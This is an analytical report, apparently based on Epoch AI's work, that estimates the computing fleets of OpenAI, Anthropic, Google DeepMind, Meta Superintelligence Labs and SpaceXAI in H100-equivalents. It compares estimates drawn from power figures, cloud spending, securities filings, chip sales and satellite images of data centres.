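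Nearly all the uncertainty about Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 comes from the total power, a single figure in an OpenAI memo. Epoch AI allows this figure to range from 1.0 to 1.9 GW, partly in case OpenAI meant facility power. At the model's median of 865 H100e per megawatt, that range alone gives 0.87 to 1.64 million H100e. Raising the share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

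### Whether to believe a rival

OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that it had a large and widening lead, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Key Context doesn't explain how OpenAI arrived at 1.4 GW, and a lead of 1.9 GW to 1.4 GW is not overwhelming. But if OpenAI did bias the 1.4 GW figure, it probably made it too low, and Anthropic would have had more.

Anthropic's spending suggests the opposite. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with having almost three-quarters as much power unless Anthropic's chips were much cheaper or arrived late in the year. Both explanations are plausible, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in total by then.

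Counts of Amazon's buildings and chips are better evidence because they are independent of OpenAI. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the Indiana campus would draw about 610 MW. The Mississippi site, if it also serves Anthropic, would add roughly 265 MW. This leaves 500 to 800 MW of the 1.4 GW for Nvidia chips, TPUs and any Trainium2 chips elsewhere. Epoch AI has no comparable count of these, so they are the least certain part of the total. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* reports that Amazon had well over a gigawatt of data centre capacity for Anthropic in the final stages of construction. This supports the general scale of the estimate, though that capacity was not yet running.

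In April 2026, when it announced an expanded agreement with Amazon, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. At 871 watts each, a million would draw 0.87 GW and provide about 660,000 H100e. Some of them arrived after December, since Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus grew by around 200,000 H100e, or 300,000 chips, in the first half of 2026. Subtracting between all and none of that growth leaves 700,000 to a million chips at the end of 2025, or roughly 0.6 to 0.9 GW. This fits Epoch AI's assumption that Trainium2 made up between 35% and 70% of the fleet's power.

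This estimate also fits Amazon's statement that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Those chips amount to about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, Anthropic was using 58% of Amazon's supply, while Anthropic's April statement implies around 70%. Either share is plausible, since Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer.

These checks make a total far below 1 GW hard to defend, because Anthropic would then have had very few Nvidia chips or TPUs. They limit the upper end less. For example, Amazon's figures don't rule out 1.7 GW if Anthropic was renting more from Google than outsiders suppose. The memo's number seems usable as a central estimate, with Epoch AI's wide range around it.

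### Disclosures since then

Neither lab appears to have published a newer total for the power it is using. OpenAI came closest in August with *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), which describes its compute strategy but gives no total. The 
article lists OpenAI's suppliers, which by then included AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Cerebras, and reports test results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house inference chip. Epoch AI's method assumes that non-Nvidia chips were a negligible part of OpenAI's fleet, which was reasonable for 2025 but will become less so. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI agreed to take 457 MW of AMD capacity from the cloud company TensorWave over six years. That contract alone equals almost a quarter of the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

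Anthropic's fleet has become more varied too. Its October prospectus lists AMD's GPUs alongside Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips, according to Forlini. The Memphis chips it rents from SpaceX are all Nvidia's. The April agreement with Amazon covers "up to" 5 GW, of which nearly 1 GW, a mix of Trainium2 and Trainium3, is to come online by the end of 2026. Adding up announcements like these would overstate what is running, because they cover capacity that arrives over several years and some set only a maximum.

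New power contracts can also be hard to convert into computing power because the customer may not have chosen the chips yet, which leaves the estimator to guess them. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes a strategy of securing data centre capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". Some of the power and building agreements run for 20 years, whereas the leases on equipment from Broadcom run for five.

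## Estimates from spending and securities filings

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so an estimator can also work out the size of their fleets from their cloud bills. The calculation needs the rate at which a lab is spending on a given date and the average price it pays:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

A year has 8,760 hours, and the formula counts all of them because a lab pays for reserved chips whether or not it uses them. At $2 an hour, one H100e costs $17,520 a year, so $1 billion a year rents about 57,000 H100e.

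Press reports usually give a lab's spending for a whole year, but a fast-growing lab spends much more in December than in January. The estimator must therefore convert the yearly totals into a run rate, which is the spending at one moment expressed as an annual amount. If a lab starts the year at a run rate of R and its spending grows exponentially by a factor of g over the year, its total for the year is R × (g − 1) ÷ ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm.

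### Anthropic at the end of 2024

No power figure exists for Anthropic in 2024, so Epoch AI uses its cloud spending, which the news outlet The Information reported as $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily through both years, it grew 2.7-fold a year, and the formula gives a run rate of about $4 billion at the end of 2024. Epoch AI thinks spending probably grew somewhat faster than that within 2025, which implies a lower starting point for the same total, so its median estimate of the run rate is $3.58 billion.

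Epoch AI's median price is $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less than that because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. On the other hand, its reported spending may include things other than chip rental, which would raise the effective price. The result is:

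$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000 H100e, and the spending run rate and price contribute almost equally to its width. Varying only the run rate across Epoch AI's range gives 160,000 to 262,000, and varying only the price gives 162,000 to 271,000. Dividing the $2.5 billion total by the same price, instead of using the run rate, would have given 146,000, about 30% too low for the end of the year.

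### Checking the method on OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, the same as Anthropic a year later, and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI has both spending and power figures for OpenAI, so it could estimate the fleet in two ways. (The power estimate for 2024 differs slightly from the 386,000 given earlier because it comes from a different run of the model.)

| End of year | From spending, H100e (90% interval) | From power, H100e (90% interval) |
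|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) |
| 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) |

The estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%. The intervals are wide, so such close agreement is partly luck. But one estimate is based mainly on spending and prices and the other on power, so their agreement makes it unlikely that either is wrong by a factor of two.

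For 2024, the estimate from spending is about a third higher than the estimate from power. One possible reason is that OpenAI was still paying for older contracts, many of which it may have signed in 2023. If its spending grew steadily, its run rate at the end of 2024 was about $10.2 billion, which would pay for 384,000 H100e at $3.03 an hour, close to the 2023 market price. Another possible reason is that spending grew slowly until early 2025 and then quickly, in which case the run rate was below $10.2 billion. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate for both years because OpenAI disclosed its power directly, whereas the run rates require assumptions about growth within each year.

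### Anthropic's spending and power in 2025

The two kinds of evidence agree less well for Anthropic. Its cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about 75% as much power as it did at the end of the year. Anthropic's less efficient chips explain a little of the gap, since its estimated fleet of 1.19 million H100e was 68% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that late growth, cheaper chips or different accounting could explain the rest, but does not say which.

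Anthropic's later spending suggests how much of the gap with OpenAI timing can explain. Downing reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. About $5.5 billion of this fell in the second quarter, when compute cost 48% of revenue (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter, an annual rate of $13.4 billion. Since spending was rising, the run rate at the end of December was probably lower. Steady growth between the 2024 and 2025 totals would put it at $10.8 billion. These two figures are 44% and 55% of OpenAI's run rate, which was about $24.4 billion if its spending also grew steadily, with the lower percentage matching the lower figure. Timing therefore explains part of the gap but probably not most of it.

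Cheaper chips would have to account for the rest. To rent 1.19 million H100e at those run rates, Anthropic must have paid between $1.03 and $1.29 per H100e-hour, whereas OpenAI's run rate and fleet imply $1.60. That discount of 20 to 35% is plausible. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, though a cloud company may keep some of the saving as profit. If chips designed by Google and Amazon provided two-thirds of Anthropic's compute and rented for 40% less than Nvidia's, its average price would have been 27% lower.

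The figures can all be roughly right only if Anthropic paid unusually low prices for its compute. At ordinary 2025 market prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, Anthropic could have rented 0.77 to 1.18 million H100e with the same run rates. This makes a fleet of about a million more likely than one of 1.4 million, though both are within Epoch AI's interval. The spending figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs relies on projections from that December, before final accounts were available.

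Anthropic's compute growth in 2025 is also uncertain. The estimates of 209,000 and 1.19 million H100e imply 5.7-fold growth in a year, but the first is based on spending and the second on power. Anthropic's spending run rate grew 3.0- to 3.7-fold over the same period. If the price of compute fell from $1.95 to about $1.45 in that time, Anthropic's compute grew four- to fivefold.

### Spending in 2026

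Outsiders can now get Anthropic's spending from its filings to sell shares to the public, instead of relying on press reports. An amended filing of 2 November added figures for the third quarter of 2026, when compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to Dina. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of this under short-term commitments and told investors that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts.

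Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to unaudited figures. The change was mainly due to the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme, according to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and it has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

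Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter was close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in 2023. You finds that its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The main evidence on OpenAI's 2026 spending is testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 total. If OpenAI's spending triples steadily over the year, its annual run rate in the middle of the third quarter was about $55 billion. Anthropic's run rate was nearly three-quarters of that, whereas its spending for all of 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's.

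Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple in 2026 because newer chips do more computing per dollar. That seems likely for capacity OpenAI reserved in advance, but less certain for capacity it had to rent at short notice, because GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, as Epoch AI reported in May.

Higher prices also mean that growth in spending can overstate growth in compute. Anthropic's bill rose by about 80% between the second and third quarters, from $5.5 billion to $9.9 billion. In the extreme case, if it paid long-term prices for everything in the second quarter and three times those prices for everything it added in the third, its fleet would have grown by only 27%.

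### SpaceX's contracts and the price of compute

The prices in two contracts with SpaceX are far above those in surveys from the year before. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to rent Google roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 through June 2029, as reported in Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). At $920 million a month, or $11.04 billion a year, Google pays $11.46 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI presumes that the chips are Blackwells, which would make them about 280,000 H100e:

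$11.04 billion ÷ (280,000 × 8,760) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

The table compares this with older prices. The 2025 figures come from SemiAnalysis surveys of three-year rentals.

| Rental | Price per GPU-hour | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, 2023 | about $3 | about $3 |
| H100, August 2025 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| H200, August 2025 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| GB200, August 2025 | $3.30 | $1.30 |
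| GB300, August 2025 | $3.96 | $1.57 |
| SpaceX to Google, from October 2026 | $11.46 | $4.50 |

Google is paying about three times the 2025 price for the same computing speed. If the chips were older Hoppers, each counted as one H100e, the price would be $11.46 per H100e-hour, which is even harder to explain.

The general rise in prices explains only a small part of the difference, since adding 30% to the survey prices gives $1.70 to $2.10. The contract's terms may explain more. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after December 2026, according to SpaceX's filing, which is quoted in the forum post *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million* (SmokingJoe, 2026). SpaceX probably charges more because it cannot count on nearly three years of income. The fee also covers ordinary processors, memory and other components, but cloud companies normally include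 these in the price of a GPU.

Google also wanted the chips quickly. It can cancel if SpaceX fails to deliver them by the end of September, subject to a one-month grace period, and its cloud division said it needed them to meet demand, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars and equals about US$30 billion.) Few sellers can have had 110,000 modern GPUs available within four months, so SpaceX could presumably charge a high price.

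Anthropic is also almost certainly paying SpaceX well above 2025 prices. For $15 billion a year, it gets all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. The price would be $6.12 per H100e-hour if Anthropic got only Colossus 1, and $4.50 if it also got about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2. To pay only $1.45, the middle of the 2025 range, Anthropic would need 1.18 million H100e, or about 84% of the 1.4 million SpaceX had at both sites in mid-2026. Epoch AI thinks that SpaceX's own lab still had around 1.1 million of those. SpaceX has a smaller contract with the AI company Reflection, for $150 million a month.

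Applying $4.50 to a lab's whole bill would still give the wrong answer, because that is the price of adding a large block of chips in a shortage, while most of a lab's fleet may be on contracts from cheaper years. The formula requires the average price across the whole fleet, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published.

### Anthropic's fleet in the third quarter of 2026

The true prices are unknown, so the table below converts Anthropic's third-quarter bill into H100e under several assumed prices to show how much the price matters. At an annual rate, the bill is $19.6 billion for long-term compute and $20.0 billion for short-term compute.

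| Long-term price per H100e-hour | Short-term price per H100e-hour | Implied fleet, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $1.45 | $1.45 | 3.1 |
| $1.45 | $2.90 | 2.3 |
| $1.45 | $4.50 | 2.1 |
| $1.90 | $4.50 | 1.7 |
| $4.50 | $4.50 | 1.0 |

The first row contradicts Anthropic's statement that short-term compute costs significantly more. The last row can't be right either, unless the estimate for 2025 is much too high, because it would mean that Anthropic had less compute than the 1.19 million H100e it started the year with. Since then, Anthropic had added about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, and Amazon had added about 200,000 at the Indiana campus in the first half of the year. These additions would bring the total to 1.67 million, before counting any growth at Google or other suppliers.

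The three middle rows, from 1.7 to 2.3 million H100e, are therefore the most plausible. The $4.50 short-term price may well be close to what Anthropic pays for much of this compute. The SpaceX contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, and if Anthropic classes it as short-term because of the 90 days' notice, it makes up three-quarters of the $5.0 billion. In the third row, short-term contracts account for half of the bill but only a quarter of the compute.

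These totals are averages for the quarter, so the fleet was probably larger by the end of September. But the bill covers "compute and infrastructure", and if any of it was spent on something other than renting chips, the totals are too high.

### Filings from larger companies

Google, Meta and SpaceX publish accounts for the whole company, which combine their labs' spending with all other spending. Their filings are therefore more useful for setting upper or lower limits on an estimate than for calculating a total.

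SpaceX's prospectus helps to show how much compute its lab rented from others in 2025. SpaceX's "infrastructure and cloud computing" expenses rose by about $1.8 billion that year, but much of the increase was probably depreciation on its own equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the lab was spending $300 million to $1 billion a year on rentals at the end of 2024, partly because 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle would have cost about $350 million a year at $2 an hour each. It puts the 2025 rate at $1 to $2 billion a year, which would pay for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at the same price. SpaceX had about 554,000 H100e in Memphis at the time, so even a large error in the rental estimate would hardly change the estimate of the lab's total compute.

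A supplier's filings can show whether a customer has started paying. In 2025, Meta agreed to buy $14.2 billion of compute from the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists two customers that each provided more than 10% of its $2 billion revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the contract's average rate. An estimate that converted the signed contract into chips at the end of 2025 would then have included compute that Meta did not yet have.

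Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a category in its accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mainly of shared AI research and development. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the AI part had reached a rate of $15 to $20 billion a year by December, but this includes salaries and data as well as chips. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, so it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin on them, and Epoch AI thinks its computing costs less than $1 per H100e-hour.

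If half the money went on compute at $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind had 0.86 to 1.14 million H100e for research alone, and a lower price would imply more. Epoch AI considers a total above a million "perhaps too high" and treats the result only as weak support for its main estimate. That estimate starts from the number of chips Google has bought.

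## Estimates from chip sales and observed data centres

Google and Meta do not publish how much power their AI labs use or how much the labs spend on computing. An estimator can still work out how many chips each company has bought and then judge what share its lab gets. This top-down method is the only practical one for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. A bottom-up method uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how many chips each data centre runs. It works best for SpaceXAI, which has most of its chips at two sites in Memphis, and it provides a check on the estimate for Anthropic.

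### From chip makers' revenue to chip owners

Dividing a chip maker's revenue by the average price of its chips gives the number sold. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to an owner because the two companies kept them and rented them out. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company seldom names its customers.

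Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership relies on two kinds of evidence about Nvidia's customers. The first is Nvidia's repeated statement that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. The second is analysts' estimates of individual companies' shares. For Google, Bloomberg estimated 7% of Nvidia's total revenue in August 2024 and 5.6% in January 2025, and chip counts by the research firm Omdia work out at 6.3%. Data centre products made up 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so 7% of total revenue is about 8% of data centre revenue.

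Epoch AI had no new analyst estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the old ones. It raised Google's share to about 9% because Nvidia's statements implied that the large cloud companies had bought more than their old shares added up to. It had a better reason to raise Meta's share from 11% to about 13%. Meta's capital spending was growing so fast that, at a constant 11%, the fraction of it going to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom.

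Large customers also pay 5 to 10% less per chip, so they get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Google's 9% share, increased by about 4% to account for the discount, is 1.2 million, close to Epoch AI's median of 1.23 million. An error of one percentage point in Google's share would change the estimate of its total fleet by only about 130,000 H100e, or 3%.

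The ownership data have had bigger errors for chips other than Google's and Meta's. In March 2026, Epoch AI used new figures from Amazon to cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* for chip sales. It had previously inferred the number from Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic. A month later, according to its *Changelog* for chip owners, Epoch AI removed about a million H100e, 5% of the world total, because it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice.

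### Chips sold and chips running

Chip makers record revenue when they deliver hardware, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip owners notes that the first recipient is often a company that assembles servers. The servers must then reach a data centre, where technicians install them. Detailed evidence on this deployment lag is scarce. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in spring 2025, and "within weeks" by the end of that year. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters.

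Because sales were growing so fast, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed lag between a chip's sale and its operation. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Each additional month of lag therefore removes about 1.3 million H100e from the estimate, more than Anthropic's whole fleet at the time.

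Applying one lag to every chip also tends to underestimate the total. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, so it was about 6.7 million a year earlier. The number running would then be a third of 20 million plus two-thirds of 6.7 million, or 11.1 million. Applying the one-year lag to every chip would give 6.7 million, and even the average lag of eight months would give only 9.6 million. Actual lags surely vary less than this, so the real error is smaller.

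Problems with a new product can also delay a whole generation of chips. Overheating in racks of GB200s held up many installations for months in early 2025, and an unusually low share of the world's chips must have been running then. Such delays eventually reduce sales too, because companies stop buying chips they cannot install. Strong sales in later quarters are therefore some evidence that customers installed the earlier chips.

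### Google DeepMind

The estimate for DeepMind is a product of three numbers:

4.98 million H100e owned × 69% running × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Google's fleet consisted of about 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips. These figures are medians from a simulation, so they do not add up exactly. The share that was running is lower than the worldwide share because Google's fleet was growing faster. It had 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, and if it had grown at a steady rate, 72% of the end-2025 total would have been in place one quarter earlier. A share of 69% implies that purchases sped up slightly during the year.

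The 46% starts from a statement by Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its Cloud business in 2025. DeepMind's models run in both halves, so the calculation needs its share of each:

(50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

The 35% is DeepMind's share of the Cloud half, which includes both the chips that run Gemini for business customers and the chips Google rents out. Nobody outside Google knows how much compute it uses to run Gemini for businesses, but Epoch AI estimates a rough ceiling by comparing Google with its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both sold more to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic probably used less than a million H100e for all its inference. Business use of Gemini therefore probably took less than a million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the Cloud half. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's share is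 20 to 61%.

DeepMind's 57% share of the internal half covers its research, the consumer version of Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search. Alphabet's spending on shared AI research suggests that research alone took about a million H100e, more than half of the 1.7 million available. Google also has strong financial reasons to keep DeepMind competitive with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and probably needs a great deal of AI compute, as do search, translation, maps and self-driving cars.

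SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure, estimating that DeepMind's training, presumably including research, took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. Training does not belong to Cloud, so this would be 80% of the internal half, leaving about 340,000 H100e for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else. Consumer Gemini alone could use that much, so the estimate is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, unless she was dividing dollars or electrical power instead of computing speed, which she did not specify. If SemiAnalysis is right and DeepMind also had 35% of the Cloud half, DeepMind had at least 1.97 million H100e in total, more than Epoch AI's median for OpenAI. Epoch AI's lower figure for DeepMind's share of the internal half seems more reasonable, because it leaves a realistic amount for Google's older businesses.

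The next table shows how far each input could move the result if the others stayed at their medians.

| Input | Median (90% interval) | DeepMind's compute, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.98 million H100e (4.25–5.85) | 1.35–1.86 |
| Share running | 69% (55–88%) | 1.26–2.02 |
| Cloud's share of Google's compute | 50% (45–55%) | 1.54–1.61 |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% (20–61%) | 1.32–2.02 |
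| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 57% (40–81%) | 1.28–1.98 |

The deployment lag affects the estimate as much as either guess about DeepMind's share. All the inputs together give a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e for DeepMind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated Google's running fleet at around 4 million H100e, compared with 3.42 million in the current model. With 4 million, DeepMind would have 1.84 million and rank first among the labs.

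There is even less evidence for the end of 2024, because Google made no comparable statement about Cloud. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind between 25% and 76% of Google's compute, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". The resulting estimate is 420,000 H100e, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 2.31 million H100e, a fifth of it AMD chips. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of the fleet, or 1.72 million H100e, was running, and that the lab used 52% of the running compute. Adding about 91,000 H100e of rented compute gives a total of 996,000 H100e for the lab, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

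The main unknown is how Meta divides its chips between the lab and its recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's range of 33 to 81% for the lab's share gives a total of 660,000 to 1.48 million H100e, a range nearly as wide as the full interval. Recommender systems are very profitable for Meta, which attributes much of its growth in 2025 to them. SemiAnalysis assigns the lab about half of the chips Meta added in 2025, similar to the roughly even split that outsiders guessed in the middle of that year.

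Meta said in early 2025 that its "core business" would take most of that year's capital spending. The lab could still have had most of the AI spending, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. For example, if AI took 70% of capital spending and the core business took 51%, the core business could have accounted for all of the 30% unrelated to AI. Its recommender systems would then have taken 21%, leaving up to 49% for the lab, or 70% of the AI spending. Meta also made this statement before its hiring campaign for the lab.

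By the end of 2024, Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, about 15% of its AI chips, which sets a lower limit on its lab's computing power that year. Epoch AI estimates the lab's computing power at 248,000 H100e. At the end of 2025, the lab would have needed about 96% of Meta's running chips to match the median estimate for OpenAI, so it very probably had less computing power than OpenAI.

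### Estimating chips from satellite images and permits

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database explains how to estimate this from satellite images. Most large AI data centres have their cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, where an analyst can count the units and fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat the equipment can remove. Epoch AI uses this estimate to calculate IT power and then the number of chips.

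At a Google site in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Most comparisons are less close. Where Epoch AI had another estimate of IT power, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, though this range slightly overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same data. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

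Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

Where images are unclear, the air-quality permits that data centres need for their diesel generators can help. The applications list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many operators install enough generators to back up the whole site, so their total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand. But the largest AI sites increasingly have only partial backup, and an application shows only what a company intends to build. When a company publishes its own chip count, that is the best evidence.

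CoreWeave's accounts can be used to test the conversion from power to chips. In 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 MW of capacity, according to Epoch AI. That is 1,472 watts per GPU, almost the same as the 1,453 watts that Epoch AI calculates from Nvidia's specifications.

### SpaceXAI's sites in Memphis

SpaceX has disclosed so much about its chips that satellite images mainly help to date them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* traces the older site from 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 200,000 Hoppers in February 2025, with another 30,000 Blackwells in July bringing the total to 276,000 H100e. Cleanview, which also uses satellite images and utility documents, agrees that the site started in September 2024.

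Images from September 2025 showed that SpaceX had removed some of the chillers and added large cooling towers, but a new substation did not yet appear to be connected to the building. Epoch AI therefore cut its estimate to 209,000 H100e until November, when the substation was due to start supplying power. An estimate based on purchases would not have included this drop and would have been about a third too high.

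For the newer site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches images to the phases described in SpaceX's share prospectus. In September 2025 the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but the gas turbines across the state border were not fully connected. The turbines were fully connected by 19 October, so Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October. The prospectus describes this cluster as about 110,000 GB200s using 210 MW. It amounts to 278,000 H100e. A second cluster, with 110,000 GB300s, was running by April 2026.

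The prospectus figures come to about 1,900 watts per GB200, only 4% more than the server power in Nvidia's specifications. The watts per chip are therefore unlikely to explain why SpaceX reported 1.0 GW for Memphis when its chips should have drawn about 0.83 GW. SpaceX probably included spare capacity or building loads, which would make the mismatch a weaker reason to lower the estimate for OpenAI.

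The two sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Smaller sites and rented chips add about 61,000, for a total of 615,000. Epoch AI gave this figure as its median when it announced its lab estimates in September 2026, and the table of labs below uses it. The model run in Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The difference apparently comes from a one-in-three chance that part of the second cluster was already running on 31 December. An image from 13 January showed its cooling equipment almost complete but with no sign of use, so the lower figure seems a little more likely.

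### Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the cooling model does not work for Anthropic's largest site. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead tracks the construction of each building and estimates its capacity from regulatory filings and Amazon's statements.

| Date | Buildings running | Estimated compute (H100e) | Evidence |
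|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 300,000 | Roofs complete for over five months |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 471,000 | Generators on buildings 8–11 look complete |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 686,000 | Time that earlier buildings took from the same state |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 818,000 | Projection from the completion of the roofs |

The first row matches Amazon's count. In October 2025, the head of its cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips (330,000 H100e) were running in Indiana. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the campus would pass a million chips by the end of the year. The images suggest only about 700,000. Including Amazon's site in Mississippi would bring the number to about a million, so the forecast may have been roughly right for Anthropic's total but not for the campus.

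Estimates like these depend on judging whether a building is in use. In February 2026, several generators at buildings 12 to 16 still looked incomplete, so Epoch AI did not count those buildings for December. If those buildings had been running, the campus would have had another 215,000 H100e, 18% of the estimate for Anthropic's whole fleet. The higher total would still fall within the interval derived from electrical power.

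### What the bottom-up count misses

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. When the database began, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 sites with about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of the world total. Data centres below 100 MW often go unnoticed, and together they could hold many chips.

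Even a complete count of data centres would not show which labs use them. Several customers can share one site, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* still marks Anthropic's use of the 214,000 H100 equivalents in Mississippi as speculative.

The method therefore works much better for some labs than for others. At the end of 2025, the Memphis sites accounted for 90% of SpaceXAI's estimated compute, and the Indiana campus for 40% of Anthropic's. OpenAI's chips were more scattered. Its main dedicated site, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e in September 2025, a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's whole fleet in December.

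The two methods are not always independent. Epoch AI takes its figure for SpaceX's chip purchases from its own analysis of the Memphis sites, so agreement between the two figures would not confirm either one. When Epoch AI lacks a chip count for a data centre, it also infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

### The five labs compared

The table gives medians for 2024, and medians with 90% intervals for 2025, in thousands of H100e. The 2025 figures are those Epoch AI announced in September 2026.

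| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | Google's chip purchases and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 (842–1,717) | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 (606–1,638) | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
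| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 (551–700) | Company statements and satellite images |

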